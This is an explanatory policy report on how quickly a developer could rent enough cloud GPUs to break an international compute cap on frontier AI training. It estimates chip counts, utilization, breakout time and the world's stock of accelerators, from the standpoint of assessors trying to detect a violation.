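# Renting cloud GPUs at short notice for a frontier AI training run

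## What surge renting is and why a compute cap makes it matter

Training a frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of current capabilities, takes a very large number of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. A developer can buy those chips or rent them from a company that runs data centers. In surge renting, a customer rents a very large amount of AI computing capacity within weeks for a single purpose, here one training run. On an unregulated market, this is mostly a question of price. It becomes a security matter if governments agree to limit how much computing may go into a model, because everyone else would have to stop a violator before it finished training.

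### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called TPUs (tensor processing units). The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. People size a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, the common yardstick, performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak on 8-bit numbers. Training runs reach only a share of a chip's peak, called utilization. At 50% utilization, sixteen H100s perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes them about a week.

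Data centers mix chips of several makers and generations, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory or the network between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e figure can differ considerably in how well they train models. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

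### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's computing among customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer, all of which use the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. The run that produces a frontier model therefore occupies only part of a leading laboratory's fleet, and such a laboratory could start a forbidden run by reassigning chips it already has. Surge renting matters more for a developer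 that starts with too few chips.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Every chip computes a share of each step, and the chips exchange results before the next step begins, so they need a fast network. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference, so it generally puts less strain on the network between machines.

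### How developers rent chips

Renting is the normal way to get frontier computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic "own very little of the hardware they use", in Epoch AI's words, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can use the very large fleets their parent companies own, although the parents keep part of that capacity for other uses.

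The companies that rent out GPUs fall into two main groups. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. SpaceX doesn't fit neatly into either group because it built its data centers for its own models but now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google.

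The terms on offer matter more to an assessor than the names. Amazon's cloud arm sets out the usual ones in AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*:

- **Reserved capacity** ties the customer to a fixed term, at AWS one or three years, in return for a lower price.
- **On-demand capacity** has no term. AWS bills it by the second, but the customer gets chips only if some happen to be free.
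- **Spot capacity** consists of machines that nobody is using at the moment. It is cheap because the provider may take them back, an awkward condition for a training run that needs all its chips at once.

AWS also sells a hybrid called Capacity Blocks, which lets customers book a cluster of GPU machines in advance. AWS recommends Capacity Blocks for training models and for spikes in demand, which makes them the closest publicly priced product to a surge contract.

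Frontier developers mostly rent compute through privately negotiated contracts that last for years. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025, and its backlog of signed business grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion. Anthropic's compute deals last between one and 20 years, as Forlini (2026) reported from the company's stock-market prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic is also leasing the data centers it is setting up to depend less on the big clouds. Partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. In August 2026 Macquarie (2026), the Australian asset manager, announced a similar venture that will build sites and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. OpenAI leased a whole 10-gigawatt campus the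 same month, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

So it is normal for a developer to rent many chips, but a surge has to happen quickly. A five-year contract often pays for buildings and chips that do not exist yet, and the provider has time to install them. A surge needs chips that are already running, which usually means chips that somebody else is using. Even so, large rentals can start quickly. According to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic signed for capacity in May 2026 and the supply ramped up over May and June.

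### What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is an agreed or legal limit on the FLOP that may be used to train a model, or on the chips a developer may use to train it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on FLOP and points out that it would slow AI without freezing it, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that the limit can also be written as a processing speed (FLOP per second) or in total processing performance (TPP). Whichever unit is used, someone must check every collection of chips large enough to break the rule.

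The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little below the compute of some near-frontier models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Post-training would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. The hardware limit fits the training thresholds, since 16 H100s need about a week to reach the monitored level, as computed above, and would need about two years at the same rate to reach the forbidden one.

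Drafters disagree about whether to count only pretraining toward the total or to add post-training and even inference, a dispute recorded in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked out how inspectors could check a cap. They used the size of the pretraining run as a stand-in for danger, but warned that a later agreement might have to cover the other phases. An assessor needs to know which rule applies before adding up FLOP, because a run heavy in reinforcement learning could be legal under one rule and a violation under another.

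The number of chips needed to violate the cap also depends on how high it is set. At 50% utilization, about 400 H100s would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, which is an ordinary rental order. Surge renting concerns a renter who wants to train a model at or near the frontier, which takes far more chips.

Renting makes enforcement harder because it changes who uses a chip without moving the chip, so a registry of chip locations would not on its own show a surge. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include such a registry, but only two include identity checks by the companies that rent out chips. Most of the eight would also put inspectors in data centers, who could notice a new workload whoever had ordered it.

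### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy. For Iran, it meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's enrichment plants and stockpile to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). Jon Wolfsthal, who had served on President Obama's National Security Council, said the year was meant to give other countries time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week.

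A well-known weakness of the nuclear version of the measure is that it covers only the time needed to produce the material. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, estimates that turning the uranium into a warhead on a missile would take a further 6 to 18 months. Similarly, a developer that has obtained enough accelerators still has to train the model.

In September 2026 *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI. It proposes that a pause should keep even a skilled and well-funded team at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. The margin is wide because AI progress speeds itself up and is hard to forecast, and the aim is for the true figure to be at least a year. According to the essay, a tighter limit on how many chips any one party may hold lengthens the breakout time.

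Breakout time has a narrower meaning in what follows. It runs from the decision to break a compute cap to the finished model that breaks it, so unlike the nuclear measure it covers the making of the dangerous thing and not only the gathering of material. It has three parts:

1. obtaining the chips;
2. getting them to work together as one machine;
3. training the model.

Renting can shorten only the time it takes to get the chips. Suppose a developer without chips wants a run that would keep 100,000 H100e busy for three months, and that getting the chips to work together takes another month. If the developer builds a data center as quickly as the fastest frontier site so far, which Finke says took around four months, the whole project takes eight months. If it rents the same chips within one month, the project takes five. Even if a cloud provider could hand them over on the day of the decision,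 the project would take four, because the wiring and software need the same work and each chip runs at the same speed whoever owns it.

A renter could take 200,000 chips and try to train in half the time. That works up to a point, but an owner with 200,000 chips would get the same speedup. The larger cluster is also harder to get working, which takes up some of the time saved in training.

Three months out of eight matters because some proposals leave no more slack than that. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. Finke derives this figure from construction times, assuming that a state outside the agreement has acquired the chips and is starting to build, and that the members need enough warning to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site takes 12 months. If that state could rent chips in data centers already running, it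 would not need to build, and the four-month figure would lose its basis.

Gan's model supports this. In its main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing as the leader. An agreement in that example stops being worth its monitoring costs once the other side has less than about 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. The inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates of any real country, so the exact months deserve little weight. Still, it seems hard to dispute that a sudden gain in computing leaves everybody else less time to respond.

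An assessor, whether in a government, a treaty body or a cloud company, therefore starts with a particular renter, run size and deadline, and asks whether the renter could complete the run by then and whether anyone would notice early enough to act before the model is finished. In the example above, there are more than four months to intervene if the order is discovered in its second week, but only days if it is discovered when training is nearly over.

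## Working out how many chips the run needs

Given a run size and a deadline, an assessor can get the number of chips from one line of arithmetic:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed on the 8-bit numbers used to define the H100e. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used 16-bit speeds to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, and they also suit a cautious estimate. At 35% utilization, an H100 performs 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 9 × 10^20 FLOP over 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 110,000 H100s to finish in a month. The same count in H100e applies to most other current accelerators, because they are also about twice as fast at 8 bits as at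 16.

| Run size (FLOP) | H100e for 30 days at 20% utilization | H100e for 30 days at 35% | H100e for 30 days at 50% | H100e for 90 days at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 770 | 370 |
| 10^26 | 190,000 | 110,000 | 77,000 | 37,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 960,000 | 550,000 | 390,000 | 180,000 |
| 10^27 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | 770,000 | 370,000 |

The earlier estimate of about 400 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month is lower than the 1,100 here only because it assumes that each chip runs at 50% of its 8-bit peak. That is 10^15 useful FLOP per second per chip, nearly three times the rate used in the 35% columns. Any chip count given without its precision and utilization could be off by that much.

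Two past runs help show which rate is realistic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data suggests OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so that cluster was worth roughly 8,300 H100s. At 35% utilization for 95 days, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is consistent with Epoch AI's list of models known to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which includes GPT-4.

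Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), appears to have been trained at a higher rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That works out to 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100, or 56% of the 16-bit peak. Both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch says are often vague, so this is weak evidence for 56% in particular, but it does suggest that a run can exceed 35%.

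For an assessor trying to catch a surge, the cautious assumption is high utilization, because it gives the smallest order that could complete the run. An assessor who assumes 20% and watches for an order of 1.9 million H100e might dismiss an order of 770,000, which a competent team could use to train the same model. The utilization a renter could achieve depends mostly on the network between the chips.

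### How long the run can last

Training for longer is the simplest way to reduce the number of chips a run needs. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

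Chips and methods keep improving while a run is under way, and a developer who starts later can use the better ones. Suppose the model must be ready by a date T, the developer starts at time s, and each year multiplies the value of a dollar of computing by g. The effective amount of training is then proportional to g^s × (T − s). Waiting raises the first factor and shrinks the second, and the product is largest when the run lasts 1/ln(g) years. Epoch puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in computing per dollar at 1.35 times, which makes g about 4 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch's median, with a range from about 6 to 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, and developers who want to keep scaling would then have to add chips faster.

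A 270-day run needs about 61,000 H100e for 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 120,000 for 10^27, which is a rough minimum for a frontier order. If an international agreement paused development and slowed progress so that g fell to 2, the best run length would rise to about 17 months, and the minimum would fall by nearly half. But a developer breaking a cap has a stronger reason to hurry than the prospect of better chips next year, since each extra month increases the chance that someone notices.

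The chips do not all have to arrive on the first day. Epoch believes engineers can, with some effort, add new chips in the middle of a run. A renter with 200,000 H100e in the first month, 400,000 in the second and 500,000 in the third would perform the same 10^27 FLOP as one with 1.1 million for a single month. It is therefore better to add up chip-days than to look for a particular number of chips on a particular date.

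### What "frontier-scale" means in late 2026

In mid-2026 Epoch AI named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. When the model was new in 2025, Transformer reported that some people thought xAI had reached 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has probably overtaken it. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations to train the model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). (The article also refers to 100,000 server racks, which at 72 GPUs each would hold 7.2 million chips, so this is surely a mistake.) The GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation,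 and each has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That cluster would need about four and a half months for 10^27 FLOP at 35% utilization, or about three months at 50%. Neither source gives the length of the run, but both durations are plausible, so the two reports are at least consistent.

Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that rate gives roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Growth may have slowed, or there may be a larger run that nobody has described publicly. Some evidence supports a slowdown. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training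 compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Less information is available about other recent models. Before the release of Grok 5, R&D World reported rumors of more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer data center in Memphis, but had no FLOP figure. A chip count alone doesn't determine how much compute a run uses. If these were Blackwell chips, a month of training would come to about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP and three months to about 1.4 × 10^27.

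When developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch looks for models whose benchmark scores match those of older models of known size. This method becomes less reliable over time, because newer models need less compute to get the same scores.

The size of a developer's data centers puts an upper limit on the compute an undisclosed run could have used. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held about 690,000 H100e in March 2026. If the whole site worked on one training run for three months at 35% utilization, it would perform nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a real Claude run could have used any amount below that. The limit is less informative for Gemini models because Google spreads its chips over many smaller sites.

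A working range for late 2026 is 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, though either end could be wrong by a factor of two or three. A renter would need 550,000 to 1.1 million H100e for one month, or 180,000 to 370,000 for three. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that data center at about 1.1 million H100e in August 2026, so a 30-day run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the entire site, which three companies currently share. The range will soon need revising. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. If they are Blackwell chips, they could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about a month.

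### Why the final run understates the need

These counts cover only the run that produces the finished model. Developers first test their methods on a smaller scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has described such experiments as essential for making sure the algorithm is right before a laboratory commits to a long and expensive pretraining run. OpenAI's spending gives an idea of how much computing this adds. Epoch, working from press reports of the company's finances, estimates that it spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Training GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, probably cost a little less than Grok 4's $500 million, so even a very large run was probably less than a tenth of one year's spending on research computing.

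Multiplying every number in the table by ten would overstate what a renter needs, though. OpenAI's research budget pays for many projects at once, including ideas that never reach a product, and a renter with a proven recipe can skip most of that work. Experiments also come before the big run and fit on smaller, separate clusters, so they add mainly to total chip-hours and to the time before training starts, and much less to the peak number of chips.

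A run can also fail, or finish but produce a disappointing model, as happened with GPT-4.5. Speaking to Transformer, You said he thought OpenAI saw the model as worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic and regarded this as a big disaster. Epoch suspects that OpenAI originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Doubling the chip-hours to cover tests and one serious restart seems reasonable for a renter with a good recipe, but is probably far too little for a newcomer.

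Reinforcement learning is the part of the compute budget that has grown fastest. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found ways to make models reason at length, and tripling post-training compute began to improve performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training under the old methods produced about the same performance as $20 million and $2 million under the new ones. Developers responded by scaling up post-training, by one estimate tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. By late 2025, the publication Transformer was reporting that the costs of the two phases were becoming comparable.

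Much of this compute goes into generating the model's attempts, most of which the developer discards once training has used their scores. Generating text also tends to leave a chip's arithmetic units waiting for data from memory, so each FLOP takes more chip time than in pretraining. If the rule counts only pretraining, a run that looks legal may therefore have taken twice the chips an assessor would expect. It is also hard to define which compute counts as training. Epoch asks, without answering, whether the training compute of a small model should include that of a larger model that wrote some of its training text.

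A renter that already holds the weights of a strong model needs fewer chips, because it can rent them for post-training alone. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3.

### What algorithmic progress does to the numbers

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute every year, as developers find better architectures, cleaner data and better training methods. Epoch estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, with a range of 2 to 6, so a model as good as last year's needs about a third of last year's FLOP. GPT-5, the best-known case, used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

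At this rate, 17 months of progress would cut the compute needed to match Grok 4 from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^26. Matching it in a month would then take 110,000 rented H100e instead of 550,000. The slow end of Epoch's range gives about 210,000, and the fast end about 43,000. Because the range is so wide, an assessor who cares more about what a model can do than about whether it breaks a rule should use the whole range, not just the middle.

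The saving goes only to developers who know the better methods, which they learned through the experiments that the table leaves out. Grok 4 used more pretraining compute than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers blame a lack of the algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had developed. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." A renter with money but no research team should therefore expect to need more FLOP than the trend implies, and one that has hired people from a leading laboratory may need less.

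### Breaking a strict cap takes far fewer chips

A training run needs about 1,100 H100e for a month, or 370 for three months, to exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. That is a hundredth of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs and about a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta held about 370,000 H100e in late 2025, so 1,100 would have been 0.3% of its capacity.

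Many developers already work at about this scale. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, of which only 156 were prominent enough for its database of notable models. The first model in the database above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one). Orders large enough for a frontier run are therefore rare, but an order large enough to break a 10^24 cap resembles the ordinary business of hundreds of companies.

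A run that barely breaks the cap would also produce a more modest model, somewhere near GPT-4's level and well behind the models that companies sell today. GPT-4 took roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is far over the cap. If methods have improved threefold a year since its release in March 2023, a developer could now match it with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. If they have improved twofold a year, the figure is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap.

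But a developer willing to break the agreement has little reason to stay just above the limit. A run at ten times the limit, 10^25 FLOP, would take about 11,000 H100e for a month. A run at a hundred times the limit would take 110,000 and, on Epoch's central trend, would be enough to match Grok 4.

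## Counting the chips that exist and who uses them

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 1.1 million H100e for a month. To judge how large that order is, an assessor needs to know how many accelerators are running in the world's data centers, but nobody publishes that number. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers them from chipmakers' revenue.

### From revenue to a number of chips

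Nvidia reports its sales in dollars. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its data center business took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from processors and most of the rest from networking equipment. To estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among the chip types on sale, mainly using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each share by an average price. For example, $30 billion in revenue from a $30,000 chip would mean Nvidia sold a million of them. A price estimate 10% too high gives a count about 9% too low.

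Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which supplies the finished chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue and a guess at its profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch relies mostly on company statements, and for Huawei's chips, on outside analysts. It rates the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment numbers to check them against, and the Trainium estimates as the least reliable.

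Most of the 90% ranges span about a factor of two, and some past corrections were large. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% after experts advised it that Google had moved to newer generations faster than Epoch had assumed. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed its volumes. That cut removed roughly 700,000 H100e, which is a considerable change to the estimate for Amazon's fleet but less than 4% of the world total.

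Epoch's count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own accelerators, which they make in fairly small numbers, and Nvidia's inventory, which stood at $21 billion at the end of 2025. It still includes chips that their owners have retired, but Epoch expects this to matter little because sales from the last two years make up most of the stock.

### Sold chips and running chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower total of more than 15 million, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. The totals probably differ mostly because they were counted on different dates. The stock was growing by about 4 million H100e a quarter in late 2025.

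Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chip may then spend weeks or months in transit, in storage or waiting for a data center to get power. CoreWeave said in early 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it was down to weeks. If the typical delay between sale and use is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, about 12 million H100e were running.

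Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that detailed evidence on delays between chip sales and installation is lacking. Overheating server racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025. A single average delay can also mislead. Suppose a third of chips go into service at once and the rest wait a year. If sales are growing quickly, assuming a one-year delay for every chip would undercount the running stock, because it would leave out the chips installed at once from the latest and largest quarters. Epoch also argues that a long industry-wide backlog would eventually show up in Nvidia's sales, since customers can't keep paying for chips they can't plug in. But customers could stockpile chips for a while to secure supply, so this argument is stronger evidence against a permanent backlog than a temporary one.

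The running total is the right figure for a surge. Its lower end is the safer guess for how much capacity a renter could draw on, but an assessor worried about missing a surge should use the upper end.

### The total in late 2026

Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). Applied to the 12 million or so H100e sold by mid-2025, that growth gives about 31 million sold by mid-2026. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Starting from 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, that rate gives sales of 5 million and then 6.3 million in the first two quarters of 2026. Added to earlier sales, these also bring the total to about 31 million. Both estimates use the same sales data, so their agreement shows only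 that the arithmetic is consistent.

If sales kept growing at the same rate, they would be about 8 million H100e in the third quarter and 10 million in the fourth, bringing the total sold to 39 million by the end of September and 49 million by the end of the year. If chips start running one to two quarters after they are sold, 31 to 39 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, compared with 12 to 16 million a year earlier.

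*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* gives one actual figure for the third quarter: Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, worth 2 million H100e and double the previous quarter. That would be a quarter of the projected 8 million. This share is plausible, since TPUs were a little under a fifth of the stock at the end of 2025 and their output had just doubled. However, Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had no booked sales by July. Slower growth would make little difference to the running total this year. If sales had stayed flat at 6.3 million a quarter from July, the range for the end of 2026 would be 31 to 38 million.

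Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports from Epoch's data that more than 60 very large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100e and 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Together, those figures imply that 44 million H100e were deployed when only about 31 million had been sold. The 12 million probably includes capacity at unfinished sites. The 27% is still useful because it suggests that nearly three-quarters of running compute is at sites that Epoch does not track individually.

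### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To divide Nvidia's sales among them, Epoch starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. This comparison led Epoch to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data center output to about 13% for 2025, from the 11% analysts estimated for 2024. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget, which seems unlikely during an AI boom. Oracle's share is less certain because the 2024 estimate depends on a single research firm.

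Google owned the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had bought about 2.3 million. Subtracting these and a rough figure for Oracle from the hyperscalers' 71% share leaves about 6 million for Microsoft and Amazon together.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, or about a million H100e. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. The world total already includes the smuggled chips because Nvidia sold them to somebody, so counting them as Chinese would raise China's share to between 6% and 13% without changing the total. Chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries are counted under their foreign owners.

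### Who uses them

Ownership shows who could rent chips out, but not who is using them now. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The estimates describe December 2025 and cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
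| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies by row. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch converts into a chip count using the mix of models Nvidia was selling and each model's power draw. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is close, at 1.64 million H100e. OpenAI's row leaves out the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about a quarter. Anthropic's row depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch's estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's fleet is largely a guess, ranging from a third to two-thirds.

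The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the stock if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. The 51% figure is a little too high, because Epoch derives its DeepMind and Meta estimates from chips in service, and slower installation would lower those estimates too. Adjusting for this gives about 47%. Epoch concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

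### What the rest does

Much of the remainder runs recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. Analysts estimate that roughly half of Meta's GPUs did this work in 2025, which would be about 800,000 H100e in service. Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's. If about 40% of Google's internal computing goes to something other than DeepMind, as Epoch assumes, its recommender systems and other products such as translation and maps use about another 700,000 H100e.

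Epoch AI does not fully break down what is left but names likely users. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other firms use accelerators for images and audio, biology or robots. Tesla said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, presumably mostly for self-driving cars. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, and Epoch does not know how much compute these use.

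OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest renters, have gained a larger share of the world's compute during 2026. In May, Epoch expected each to have about four times as much compute by the end of the year, compared with about three times for the world. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch assumes for Meta's long contracts, the third-quarter spending would pay for about 3.4 million H100e, so fourfold growth looks possible but somewhat optimistic. Together the two companies may be using 9 to 12 million H100e by the end of 2026, a quarter to a third of what is running.

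### How much is rented out at all

Chips can be on the market only if their owners rent them to outsiders. The best evidence concerns Google, whose chief financial officer said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025 and just over half would in 2026. Half of Google's running fleet was about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assigns roughly a third of the cloud half to DeepMind because Google Cloud also sells access to Google's own Gemini models. This leaves about 1.1 million H100e for outside customers, including Anthropic.

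Oracle rents out nearly all of its AI chips. If it bought 5% to 8% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, its fleet was 650,000 to 1 million H100e, with perhaps three-quarters in service. CoreWeave's fleet is better documented because the company publishes its power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100e (range 758,000 to 805,000). CoreWeave planned to double its capacity to 1.7 gigawatts during 2026, which would bring its fleet to 1.6 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on how many of the new chips are Blackwells.

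There are no comparable chip counts for Lambda and Nebius. Epoch says their revenue is a small fraction of CoreWeave's, and CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, Lambda and Nebius had well under 800,000 H100e between them.

The smaller clouds may still add up to a lot. About a quarter of all Nvidia compute, over 3 million H100e, belongs to owners that Epoch cannot list, and Epoch thinks neoclouds may hold most of it. The next 15 Western neoclouds account for less than 800,000, so much of the rest must belong to firms that are smaller or based outside the West. Some of the unlisted owners are national projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" and which made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. The 3 million also includes smuggled chips, so the capacity for rent is smaller than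 it looks.

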